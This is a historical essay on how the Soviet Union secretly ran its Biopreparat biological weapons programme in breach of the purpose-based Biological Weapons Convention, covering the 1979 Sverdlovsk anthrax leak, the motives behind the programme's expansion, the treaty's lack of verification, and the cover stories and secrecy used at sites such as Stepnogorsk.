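# Biopreparat and the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak: how the Soviet Union cheated on a ban defined by purpose

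## The ban on biological weapons and why purpose decides what it forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and, with the United States and the United Kingdom, was one of its three depositaries, the governments that hold a treaty's official papers. The Soviet Union also ran a secret biological weapons programme, which *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) calls by far the largest in the world. Part of the programme was in closed military institutes, including one in Sverdlovsk from which anthrax spores escaped in 1979. Much of the rest was in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical and microbiological organisation. The treaty provided no inspectors who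 might have found the programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale from a defector in 1989, and Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

Estimates of how long the cheating lasted vary with the starting point. Zilinskas counts more than 20 years, from the decision to build a new programme at the start of the 1970s. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives nearly two decades. Strictly, the breach lasted 17 years, from the treaty's entry into force to March 1992, the earliest end date the US government would accept.

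### What Article I forbids

Article I bars each party from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining microbes or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work, such as making vaccines, prevents disease.) The article also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use these microbes or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It lists no forbidden organisms and sets no numerical limit on amounts. A culture of bacteria becomes illegal when its owner has no peaceful reason for holding that kind of organism, or that much of it. The ban is purpose-based, meaning that the same material or activity is lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for.

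Anthrax shows how the rule works. The bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, kills livestock and sometimes people, so a country with large herds has good reason to vaccinate. Soviet veterinary services vaccinated 38.4 million animals in 1947 and 140 million in 1960, according to Zilinskas, and yearly anthrax deaths among domestic animals fell from 30,500 to 3,500 over that period. A campaign of that size needs vaccine plants that grow bacteria in bulk in closed tanks called fermenters. It also needs virulent strains, from which Soviet researchers derived their harmless vaccine strains and with which they infected vaccinated animals to test the vaccine. Article I permits all of this. If the same institute grows the same virulent culture in the same fermenter to fill a bomb, it breaches the article from the day it starts, even though the work may look no different.

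Arms-control writers call such materials and equipment dual-use, meaning usable for both permitted and prohibited purposes. The ban's wording about quantity does help an outsider judge purpose, since a stock of virulent bacteria far larger than any vaccine test requires has no innocent explanation. But the outsider has to see the stock and know how much the permitted work needs. Zilinskas describes Soviet offensive and defensive research running side by side, frequently in the same institutions, so a visitor to one of them could have watched genuine vaccine research all day.

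The clause on weapons and equipment also depends on intention, though it looks firmer because a bomb has no medical use. The United States objected when a party reserved the right to decide for itself which items the clause covers. It read the clause as covering items whose design shows they could have no other use, and items whose makers intended them to be capable of the forbidden use. An ordinary fermenter would not meet either criterion, and *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, observes that few items would.

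A ban on countable objects works differently. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between set limits, including the Soviet SS-20. The two sides could exchange numbers, watch the destruction and check that the count had reached zero, without having to establish what any missile was for. A single missile found afterwards would have been a violation.

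The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, also defines its weapons by purpose. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, explains that its drafters added lists of chemicals and threshold quantities to decide where inspection applies. Diplomats tried in the 1990s to write thresholds for microbes, but microbes reproduce, so a laboratory holding less than the permitted amount could exceed it within hours. A list of organisms also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of yet. Revill credits the purpose test with keeping the biological ban current through decades of scientific change. The Soviet programme of the 1970s set out to engineer strains that do not exist in nature. Article I covered all of them, but a list drawn up in 1972 might well have missed them.

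Other articles protect peaceful work, and so they also protect anyone who uses it as cover. Article X gives parties the right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how for peaceful biology. Article II required them to destroy their weapons holdings or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. A weapons plant that switched to making vaccines could therefore lawfully keep its fermenters.

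### What a suspicious government could do

Two articles deal with suspected cheating. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problem that arises. A government can formally satisfy the duty to consult by meeting its accuser and denying everything. Article VI allows a party to complain to the United Nations Security Council, attaching "all possible evidence". The Council may then open an investigation, and every party must cooperate with it. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto any such investigation, including one into itself.

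The demand for evidence raised another difficulty, because evidence about a secret programme is mostly intelligence. Cross and Klotz (2021), in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, suggest that Britain and the United States avoided the treaty's own procedures because using them would have meant showing sensitive material to too many people. The two governments confronted the Soviet Union privately in May 1990.

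No state lodged an Article VI complaint until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. In November, the Security Council voted on a Russian proposal for a commission of inquiry, which only Russia and China supported.

The treaty created no inspectorate, and its parties had no right to visit one another's laboratories and no duty to declare their own. In 1986 they agreed to exchange data on certain laboratories every year to build confidence. Leitenberg (1996) records in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* that the first Soviet return, of October 1987, named five laboratories under the Ministry of Defence. The large civilian network came to light only in 1989, through that year's Soviet return and the defector's testimony. The treaty still has no inspectorate. Revill puts its whole budget for 2023 at $2.1 million, with a support staff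 of four, whereas the body that polices the chemical treaty spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections in 2022 alone.

### Why the negotiators accepted a treaty without checks

The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* begins its history of the negotiations with a British draft of July 1969 that covered only biological weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and talks stalled until 30 March 1971, when it and its allies introduced their own draft covering only biological weapons. By August the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical texts. The General Assembly commended the treaty in December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, in part because it found the international controls inadequate. China, which had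 taken no part in the negotiations, later called the treaty a "sham".

The Americans knew about the gap. They thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse verification, meaning agreed procedures by which parties check on one another, if it involved visits to Soviet territory. James Leonard, the chief US negotiator, called the convention a "gentleman's agreement", as Cross and Klotz report. The US government had judged Soviet attitudes correctly, since Moscow accepted no on-site inspection under any arms treaty until the second half of the 1980s. The practical choice in 1971 was between a ban without inspectors and no ban, and the drafters thought a rule against the weapons was worth having even if nobody could enforce it.

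They also believed that they were banning something of little military value. The great powers now relied on nuclear weapons for mass destruction, and President Nixon had already unconditionally renounced the American biological programme in November 1969. The lack of checks would do little harm only if every signatory shared this low opinion of the weapons, since nobody would then bother to cheat. Between 1969 and 1971, however, the Soviet leadership came to the opposite conclusion and decided on a large new programme.

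Soviet obstruction only partly explains the missing checks. After the Cold War, the parties, including Russia, spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have allowed visits to randomly selected sites and investigations of alleged breaches. The United States withdrew its support in 2001. The American objection, as Klotz (2019) describes it, was that a state could develop a weapon in an innocent-looking laboratory and convert pharmaceutical fermentation plants to produce it shortly before use. He replies that the protocol was meant to provide transparency, a lower standard than proof of compliance, and that visits could meet that standard. His reply is a persuasive defence of the visits, but it concedes that even a cooperative host cannot easily prove that a dual-use plant has no hidden purpose.

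### The two arms of the Soviet programme

The 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence directed both the military and civilian arms of the Soviet programme. The military arm consisted of the ministry's own closed institutes, the most important of which were at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Like other secret military sites, these places had guards and restricted access.

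Biopreparat was the core of the civilian arm. Leitenberg dates its founding to a Communist Party Central Committee directive of 1973, while Zilinskas traces the order to a top-secret edict of 1971. Biopreparat employed about 25,000 people in the 1980s and made a wide range of ordinary medical and industrial products. Some of its facilities worked only on weapons, but Leitenberg found no information on what share of the organisation did. Institutes under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture also took part. Because the civilian arm's staff and products belonged to the civilian economy, fences could not hide it, and it depended on a cover story, a prepared false account of what each site was for.

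The anthrax spores that leaked in 1979 came from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), not from a Biopreparat plant, as popular accounts often say. The Ministry of Defence had taken over a former infantry school there, and the first scientists arrived in 1949, more than two decades before Biopreparat existed. The Soviet declaration of 1987 listed the institute under the Ministry of Defence. The confusion probably arose partly because, after the accident, the programme moved the plant's production role to a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The leak could expose one military institute, but it revealed nothing about the civilian network, which stayed hidden for another ten years.

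Anthrax takes three main forms, depending on how the bacterium enters the body, so doctors who can establish which form killed a patient know a good deal about where the infection came from. Cutaneous anthrax begins when spores, the bacterium's tough dormant form, get into a cut or graze, usually on someone who handles infected animals or their hides. It produces a dark sore, and most patients recover with treatment. Gastrointestinal anthrax comes from eating meat from an infected animal. Inhalational anthrax comes from breathing in spores, and it is rare in nature and the deadliest of the three. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, which could explain cutaneous and gastrointestinal cases but not a cluster of inhalational ones.

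### Timeline, 1969 to 1994

The treaty dates below follow the U.S. Department of State; those for the Soviet programme and its exposure come mainly from Leitenberg.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 1969 | Britain submits a draft treaty that covers biological weapons only |
| 25 November 1969 | President Nixon renounces biological weapons and confines US work to defence |
| 30 March 1971 | The Soviet Union drops its demand for a joint chemical and biological treaty |
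| 10 April 1972 | The BWC opens for signature in Washington, London and Moscow |
| 1973 | A Central Committee directive establishes Biopreparat |
| 26 March 1975 | The BWC enters into force |
| April 1979 | Anthrax spores escape from Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk |
| September 1986 | BWC parties agree to exchange data on laboratories each year |
| 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defects to Britain |
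| 1991 | British and American officials make their first visits to Soviet biological sites |
| January to April 1992 | President Yeltsin acknowledges the violation and bans further offensive work |
| September 1992 | Russia, Britain and the United States issue the Trilateral Agreement on mutual site visits |
| April 1994 | US officials report evidence that offensive work continues in Russia |
| September 1994 | BWC parties set up a group to draft binding measures to strengthen the treaty |

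## Why the Soviet leadership expanded its weapons programme as it signed the ban

By the end of 1971, two years after President Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet leadership had decided to greatly expand its own programme. In April 1972 it signed the treaty that outlawed the work. Historians have had to reconstruct the decision from interviews because the Soviet documents on it remain closed. The fullest reconstruction is a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They interviewed about a dozen scientists from the programme over roughly a decade, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book.

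Most of these witnesses came from Biopreparat, the civilian arm, where even managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. They knew only what military colleagues had let slip about those decisions. Zilinskas notes that the officers who ran the programme have spoken only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Another research team interviewed senior Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993, but the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in its two volumes. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published some internal Kremlin papers, but they date from 1989 and 1990 and concern how to answer Western accusations. Leitenberg and Zilinskas list the programme's motive among the questions they could not settle.

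Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971. In his testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg says the Communist Party's Central Committee gave its approval "precisely at the end of 1971".

### Ovchinnikov and the money for genetics

The existing programme, which dated from 1928, was in poor shape. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, said that it achieved so little in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Most of the defence ministry's top officials had come to think that nuclear weapons were far superior to biological ones. Soviet biology was also recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics. His influence lasted until 1964, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand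 molecular biology.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist with many Western contacts, wanted to close the gap. He had joined the party in 1962 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soon afterwards he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that national defence required applying modern biotechnology to biological weapons, and that the work would need a commitment like the one behind the Soviet nuclear project. He modelled the letter on a 1938 memorandum in which a physicist urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. Leitenberg's lecture slides, published by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, attribute the letter to Ovchinnikov and three colleagues and describe their motive as parochial, since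 they were competing for research money.

Former colleagues say Ovchinnikov remarked that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation. His main witness on the memorandum, the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, never read the document himself, but friends in the Academy had described it to him.

People outside the weapons programme support some of the story. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985 and recorded his claim that Brezhnev had personally backed the modernisation of Soviet biology to benefit medicine and agriculture. In 2013 the director of Ovchinnikov's old institute praised him for persuading the leadership to fund "biosecurity", and cited joint party and government decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985. Neither account mentions an offensive programme,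 but together they make it likely that Ovchinnikov had influence with Brezhnev and that his lobbying secured the funding.

The technology he was promoting barely existed. Researchers published the first experiments combining DNA from different sources only in 1972. According to the CISSM slides, every agent that the Soviet Union produced and stockpiled was an older, unmodified one, and the engineered agents were not ready until about 1990. The delay hardly mattered to a scientist who wanted laboratories and staff, because the funding came at the start.

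### Smirnov and a Politburo that deferred to the military

Ovchinnikov also had to win over the General Staff, the military's central planning body. His ally there was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor whom Domaradskij called "our apologist for biological warfare". Smirnov had organised the evacuation of about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov during the Second World War. He later served as minister of health and took charge of the biological programme in the 1950s. When the 15th Directorate replaced his department, he ran that until he retired in 1985.

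In the late 1960s Smirnov was defending his programme against officers who thought it useless. He could argue that genetic engineering might produce weapons no enemy had prepared for, and that the Americans might develop them first. Zilinskas infers that he used both arguments, though no record of what he told his colleagues has emerged. He may also have cited a 1970 article in a U.S. Army journal about hypothetical "ethnic weapons", which would harm only certain populations. A Soviet officer could easily have taken it for official policy, because a Soviet military journal would hardly have printed such a piece without approval. Zilinskas also cites a 1977 article by two retired Soviet generals on American "genetic weapons", but it appeared too late to have influenced the decision and shows only what some officers later believed or claimed.

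Smirnov faced little scrutiny from above. General Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff strategist, recalled that Brezhnev took little interest in military affairs and trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left the minister of defence to determine what forces the country needed. The General Staff also defined the threats those forces had to meet, so the same institution estimated the danger and chose the response. It relied on the GRU, the military intelligence service, which often exaggerated American strength in ways that helped the generals win funding. Very few officials knew that a biological programme existed, so most of the remaining potential critics could not object to it.

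Zilinskas concludes from this that the Politburo probably delegated the decision to the General Staff, where he thinks nobody objected. Leitenberg's slides describe the defence ministry as "not enthused" and say it partly carried on with its old methods. He suggests that the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that oversaw weapons development, must have pushed for the programme. Zilinskas thinks the commission became crucial only later. If Leitenberg is right, the scientists and the arms industry drove the expansion more than the armed forces did.

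It remains unclear what the weapons were for. Former scientists guessed that they were meant for a war with China, or for attacks on Americans who had survived a nuclear exchange. The weapons could not deter an enemy who did not know about them, so their value had to lie in surprise. Leitenberg raises the possibility that there was no coherent plan and the programme was weapons procurement "run amok".

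Brezhnev may also have had a political reason to approve the programme while negotiating treaties. He was improving relations with Washington despite opposition at home. In 1971 he reportedly assured the Politburo that the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists for a while, take their credits and technology, and meanwhile continue "massive military programs". On that view, he could sign the ban and break it as part of the same policy.

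### Disbelief in the American renunciation

The United States tried to show that it had ended its biological weapons programme by destroying its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and inviting Soviet officials to inspect the results. In August 1972 the Soviet minister of health, Boris Petrovsky, led a party of four to former weapons buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of American biological weapons research. The buildings were to become cancer laboratories, but the conversion had hardly begun, and the visitors saw one much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Nicholas Wade, who covered it for *Science*, wondered whether the Russians suspected that offensive research was continuing.

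The visit did not cause the Soviet decision, which came earlier, but it shows how little such a tour could prove. Petrovsky could see that the Army had moved out, but he could not tell whether it had moved the work elsewhere.

Soviet officials came to favour the theory that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and handed the research to universities and private companies. The theory had some basis. The Army told Congress in 1977 that, before 1969, the American programme had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms. The United States could open Fort Detrick, but it could hardly prove that none of these universities and companies was still doing weapons research. Soviet officials may have found the theory convincing partly because the Soviet Union was then itself doing much the same, placing weapons research inside nominally civilian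 institutes.

It is hard to say how many of them believed that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Every scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the state security service, said so. The KGB never offered any evidence, and some listeners thought the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas supposes that the heads of the intelligence services knew the truth and did not pass it down. According to The New York Review of Books, the authorities saw the treaty as a chance to gain a monopoly and told their scientists that it was a cover for American weapons work. According to Leitenberg's slides, Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, also described the policy as deliberate deception.

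The chronology fits both fear and opportunism. Leitenberg points out that the Soviet Union set up most of the institutes that violated the ban after 1972, when the United States had already dismantled its programme. Soviet leaders could have expanded theirs to exploit the American withdrawal, or because they feared the Americans had only hidden their programme. Smirnov could have been sincere in that fear even if the officials who approved his budget were not.

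### Did American disinformation feed the suspicion?

The United States may itself have encouraged the suspicion. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) describes an American operation that used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false reports about biological weapons. The best known of these agents was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans.

By Leitenberg's account, the operation began around 1965, when the United States still had a real programme, and it first aimed to mislead Moscow about which microbes the Americans had chosen. After November 1969 it was used to convince Moscow that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme despite Nixon's announcement. In mid-1971 the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which helped run such operations, mentioned it at a briefing for State Department officials. One of them alerted the National Security Council,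 and the government shut the operation down. Leitenberg does not know whether it ended with a final message to Moscow, or what that message would have been.

The false message circulated while Soviet leaders were making up their minds, which suggests it may have influenced them. FAS reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing belief. But no direct evidence connects the operation to the decision. Leitenberg found no trace of it in the available Politburo documents or in any version of the scientists' memorandum, and none of his informants had heard of it.

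That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the known Politburo papers date from the second half of the 1980s and the informants were mostly civilians without access to raw intelligence. They would probably not have known about Polyakov's reports even if those reports had been decisive. The operation also casts doubt on Zilinskas's assumption that Soviet intelligence chiefs knew the Americans had stopped, because their files may have contained false reports that the American programme was continuing.

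In a top-secret decree of 17 August 1967, the Soviet leadership reviewed the evidence of a large American chemical and biological programme and ordered matching preparations. Garthoff found a reference to the decree in the index of closed files but could not obtain the text. The American programme was real in 1967, so Soviet suspicion had a sound basis before anyone in Washington told Moscow that Nixon's renunciation was false. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov also had their own reasons to sustain that suspicion. The disinformation probably made their case easier to argue, but nothing suggests that the programme depended on it.

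### A secret decree, a public decree and three founding dates

The leadership carried out its decision through two decrees. The top-secret edict of 1971 gave high priority to biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The second decree, in 1974, set up a civilian programme to promote biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. This programme gave Ovchinnikov the modern biology he had wanted, and it also made a large new investment in microbiology look unremarkable.

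Several administrative steps came between the two, which is why sources disagree about when Biopreparat began. The table combines dates from Zilinskas, an FAS guide to Russian agencies, and the civilian order of April 1974.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1971 | A top-secret decree orders the creation of Biopreparat |
| 1972 | The government forms a council on molecular biology and genetics that includes the Ministry of Defence |
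| January and June 1973 | The Ministry of Defence and then the Central Committee issue the decisions behind the 15th Directorate |
| 1973 | A joint party and government decree creates Biopreparat to carry out the council's programme |
| 24 April 1974 | The civilian agency for the microbiological industry issues the order that sets up Biopreparat |
| 1974 | The public decree promotes civilian biotechnology |

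The three founding dates most likely mark successive stages, though this is unproven because the 1971 decree is still secret. On this reading, the leadership ordered the creation of Biopreparat in 1971, before it signed the treaty. It then formally authorised the organisation in 1973 and gave it a place in the civilian economy in 1974. Two months after the April order, Biopreparat took over existing plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

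### Fear, opportunity and a ban without checks

The treaty's final wording suited such a programme, because the United States and the Soviet Union had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Neither government then had a reliable way to reassure the other. American openness at Fort Detrick could not prove that universities were not doing weapons work, and the Soviet Union could declare that it possessed no biological weapons without having to provide evidence.

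Inspections would have mattered whether Soviet leaders were driven more by fear of the United States or by the desire for a monopoly on biological weapons. Regular access to American sites might have weakened Smirnov's case by reducing that fear, though inspectors could not have covered every company and university. American openness would not have changed the minds of leaders who wanted a monopoly, but the risk that inspectors would discover the Soviet programme might have. Zilinskas counts the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision to expand it.

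## How Biopreparat hid weapons work inside a civilian industry

The Soviet leadership counted on secrecy when it expanded the biological programme, but the expansion made secrecy harder because it required factories and tens of thousands of employees, including geneticists and engineers, many of them from civilian life. Biopreparat had to hide the purpose of the work from foreign governments, the towns around its sites, most Soviet officials and much of its own staff. No single story would have satisfied all of them, so Biopreparat used several layers of cover, and what people heard depended on how close they were to the work.

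### A civilian agency under military command

Biopreparat was formally part of Glavmikrobioprom, the state agency for the microbiological industry, but in practice it answered to the armed forces. Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999), in *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, report that the Ministry of Defence funded it and that its head held the rank of lieutenant general. Its first director, Vsevolod Ogarkov, was a major general in the reserves. Yuri Kalinin, a lieutenant general in the reserves, ran it from 1980 until 2001.

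The 15th Directorate coordinated Biopreparat's institutes with the military ones, and the Military-Industrial Commission oversaw every stage from building a plant to producing the finished weapon. Tasks also came through the secret council on molecular biology and genetics, where officers and arms-industry officials sat with representatives of the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, approved its members. Biopreparat's formal job was to carry out the council's programmes, so an institute could receive a military order that looked like a scientific assignment.

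This arrangement hid who funded and directed the work. A foreign analyst listing the defence ministry's biological sites would have left Biopreparat out. Soviet officials could be equally mistaken about institutes in their own ministries. The Scientific Research Agricultural Institute at Gvardeyskiy in Kazakhstan, for instance, belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture, but its director held military rank and visitors had to pass three security posts.

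The programme used civilian bodies for their skills as well as for concealment. Zilinskas points out that none of the ministries that made Soviet arms worked in modern biotechnology. There was also a precedent in a secret decree of 1928, which ordered the civilian health commissariat, which ran at least 35 research institutions, to carry out military requests for biological work. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, knows of no other country that gave its health agency such a role.

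Secret institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. The Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was Box 2076, and the 15th Directorate was Box A-1968. These addresses hid what an institute did, but anyone who saw one could tell that the institute was secret.

### Medicines as cover

By 1988 Biopreparat had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Its real products and customers helped it avoid the suspicion that a front company with nothing to sell might have aroused. They also gave it ordinary reasons to buy industrial equipment, recruit microbiologists and keep dangerous bacteria. This cover worked best on suppliers, foreign companies and intelligence analysts, who might learn that a factory existed but could not easily tell how much of its work was medical.

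Estimates of the medical share differ widely. FAS's *Biopreparat* divides the staff more or less evenly between new weapons and work on "cures and antidotes". The CISSM slides put the institutes' civilian work at 15 percent and describe it as cover. The two figures probably measure different things, since FAS counts people across the whole organisation, including its factories, while the slides refer to what the institutes did. FAS also counts antidotes as peaceful work, although an army that plans to use a disease as a weapon needs to protect its own troops from it. Biopreparat as a whole may therefore have been a large medical producer even if its main institutes did little medical work.

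The weapons programme also drew on the Soviet anti-plague system, a network of institutes and field stations run by the Ministry of Health that monitored plague and other dangerous infections. Its researchers had orders to tell Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defence about any especially virulent strain they found. Analysts at the defence ministry followed the system's research projects and asked the health ministry for whatever interested them. Field doctors who collected samples during an outbreak needed no cover story, because they were doing real public-health work and did not know where some of their results went.

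Biopreparat became more important to civilian medicine after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Kanatjan Alibekov, its first deputy director from 1988, dealt with several Western pharmaceutical companies. He was also a colonel who had run the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. He defected to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek.

### Factories held ready for war

Some of Biopreparat's factories were older than the treaty. In 1957 the Soviet government began building a plant at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, and in August 1958 it ordered another at Omutninsk, in the Kirov region. Both were to make civilian microbiological products in peacetime and switch to biological agents in an emergency. The Ministry of Defence also set up a technical bureau in August 1958 to develop technology for such plants and keep their military sections ready. Biopreparat took over the two plants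 in 1974, and most of the bureau's key staff moved to it that year.

Planners set up this reserve production capacity before the BWC existed, because they wanted factories that would be useful in peacetime as well as in war. Once the treaty was in force, the same arrangement made cheating much easier to hide. A country that can produce an agent at short notice needs a smaller stockpile, which leaves less evidence for an outsider to find. An inspector who visited such a plant in peacetime might have found a factory making a lawful product, with some of its buildings idle.

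Leitenberg argues in his slides that capacity on this scale "certainly" implied an intention to use the weapons, and that after 1971 the purpose could not have been retaliation. The first point is persuasive, since there is little reason to maintain a wartime anthrax plant without some plan for the anthrax. The second is weaker, because officers who did not believe the American renunciation could still have seen the plants as a means of retaliation.

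Bozheyeva and colleagues count six mothballed Biopreparat plants intended for the "special time", the programme's phrase for mobilisation for total war. The Ministry of Agriculture also had reserve plants, including sites at Pokrov and Vladimir. Reserve capacity protected the programme from anyone looking for an operating weapons factory. It also let many employees spend years making civilian goods without taking part in their plant's intended wartime work.

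### Legends, code names and clearances

The Soviet term for a cover story was a "legend", and a Biopreparat institute had two. The local population heard the open legend, that the institute did civilian work. The closed legend was that it was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a special F clearance officially knew that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute near Novosibirsk, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance, according to the CISSM slides.

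The closed legend was for questions that the open one left unanswered. A regional official might ask, for example, why a drug laboratory needed armed guards. Zilinskas learned from a former Biopreparat scientist that such an official would hear that the research was defensive and therefore secret. This explained the guards and gave a loyal citizen a reason to stop asking. Because defensive research was legal, someone who saw through the open legend would find a lawful military secret and might well assume there was nothing more to find.

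This second story was plausible because the defence programme was real. Its code name was Problem 5, and the anti-plague system led it from the 1960s. The offensive programme against people was called Problem F or Ferment, the Russian word for "enzyme". The Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate programme for weapons against livestock and crops, called Ekologiya, or "ecology". An enzyme project in the microbiological industry sounded ordinary, as did an ecology project in the agriculture ministry. Even in internal documents, the Central Committee referred to biological weapons only as "special problems".

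Scientists working on Ferment knew about Problem 5 because they used it as their cover story. Most people working on Problem 5, except perhaps some institute directors, knew nothing about Ferment, so they could sincerely deny any weapons work. The two programmes may have been less separate than their code names suggest. NTI's *Russia's Major Elements of the Soviet BW Program (1973-1992)* (2011) describes the extent of Problem 5's offensive work as unclear, and Zilinskas reports that two anti-plague institutes contributed to the weapons programme in ways that nobody has established.

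The clearance system kept information from senior officials as well as junior staff, so a Soviet diplomat could deny the programme abroad without knowing the denial was false. Zilinskas says the biological programme had a higher classification than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. According to Leitenberg, by about 1990 only four people were supposed to "know everything": Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary responsible for the defence industry. Leitenberg assumes the Military-Industrial Commission knew as well.

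It is less certain that the legends deceived the staff. Zilinskas thinks most of the scientists, engineers and technicians were unaware of their work's ultimate purpose. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, disagreed. He said only someone barely out of infancy could have failed to understand what the work was for. Both men relied on imperfect evidence. Former employees have an obvious reason to say they did not know, and Domaradskij, who saw the programme from near the top, may have overestimated what a technician could infer from a single task.

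The authorities also controlled what the staff knew about the law. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, announced that the BWC had come into force but did not print Article I or Article II. Former Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty. At the military institutes, superiors did tell scientists about it, and added that the Americans were breaking it. Even an employee who saw through the legend and guessed that he was working on weapons might not have known that the work was illegal. If he had known, he could have offered an outsider only his suspicions and what he had seen in his own laboratory.

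### Control of papers, publications and foreign contacts

The KGB had two departments in every institute, which handled security, kept the documents and records, and controlled all communications. An employee could not simply take home a file that showed what a project was for. Two former anti-plague scientists recalled that KGB officers broke into a colleague's office safe in Rostov and stole all his handwritten notes on his genetic research.

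A civilian institute that never published would have looked odd, and anti-plague scientists were able to publish some of their results. None of these papers described the research as defence against biological weapons. Zilinskas finds this ironic, since the Soviet Union could lawfully have acknowledged such work. But doing so would have weakened the closed legend. Biopreparat could hardly tell a local official that its research was secret because it was defensive if Soviet journals openly published defensive research. The gap in the literature was a possible but weak clue for foreign readers, because Soviet institutions kept a great deal secret for more mundane reasons.

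Foreign contacts were the hardest to control because the programme needed them. Its scientists were trying to catch up with Western genetics. A pharmaceutical organisation also had good commercial reasons to meet foreign companies, so banning such meetings would have made the civilian label less believable. But the people senior enough to represent an institute to foreigners often knew about its weapons work. Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, was visiting France when he defected in 1989.

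### One plant in detail: Stepnogorsk

The plant at Stepnogorsk combined all these methods. Construction began in 1982, three years after the Sverdlovsk leak. The site was in the steppe of northern Kazakhstan, 14 kilometres from the town. Alibek arrived as director at the end of 1983. He recalled in his memoirs that an intelligence officer took the secret decree out of a red folder, stood behind him while he read, and let him see only the sections about his duties. His orders were to turn the site into a munitions plant that would eventually replace Sverdlovsk.

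The builders put the new plant directly behind a civilian factory called Progress, whose former deputy director managed the construction. Progress supplied the weapons plant with heat, electricity and trained staff, so much of what the plant used could appear to be for Progress. Eurasianet's *Kazakhstan's Stepnogorsk* reports that the official product was fertiliser. The weapons plant also did some genuine civilian work, developing vaccines, diagnostic tests, herbicides and medicines, and giving Progress a better process for making ethanol.

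Stepnogorsk served the Soviet uranium industry and did not appear on any public map until 1995. Anyone who wondered about the guards or the town's absence from maps could also attribute both to nuclear work.

Between 1984 and 1987 the programme moved core specialists and equipment from Sverdlovsk to the new plant, whose workforce grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. The deputy director came from the military institute in Kirov, and some of the staff held military rank. The move put anthrax production under a civilian name after the accident had drawn attention to a military site. But anyone who could trace the military specialists' careers would have found a connection between the two arms of the programme.

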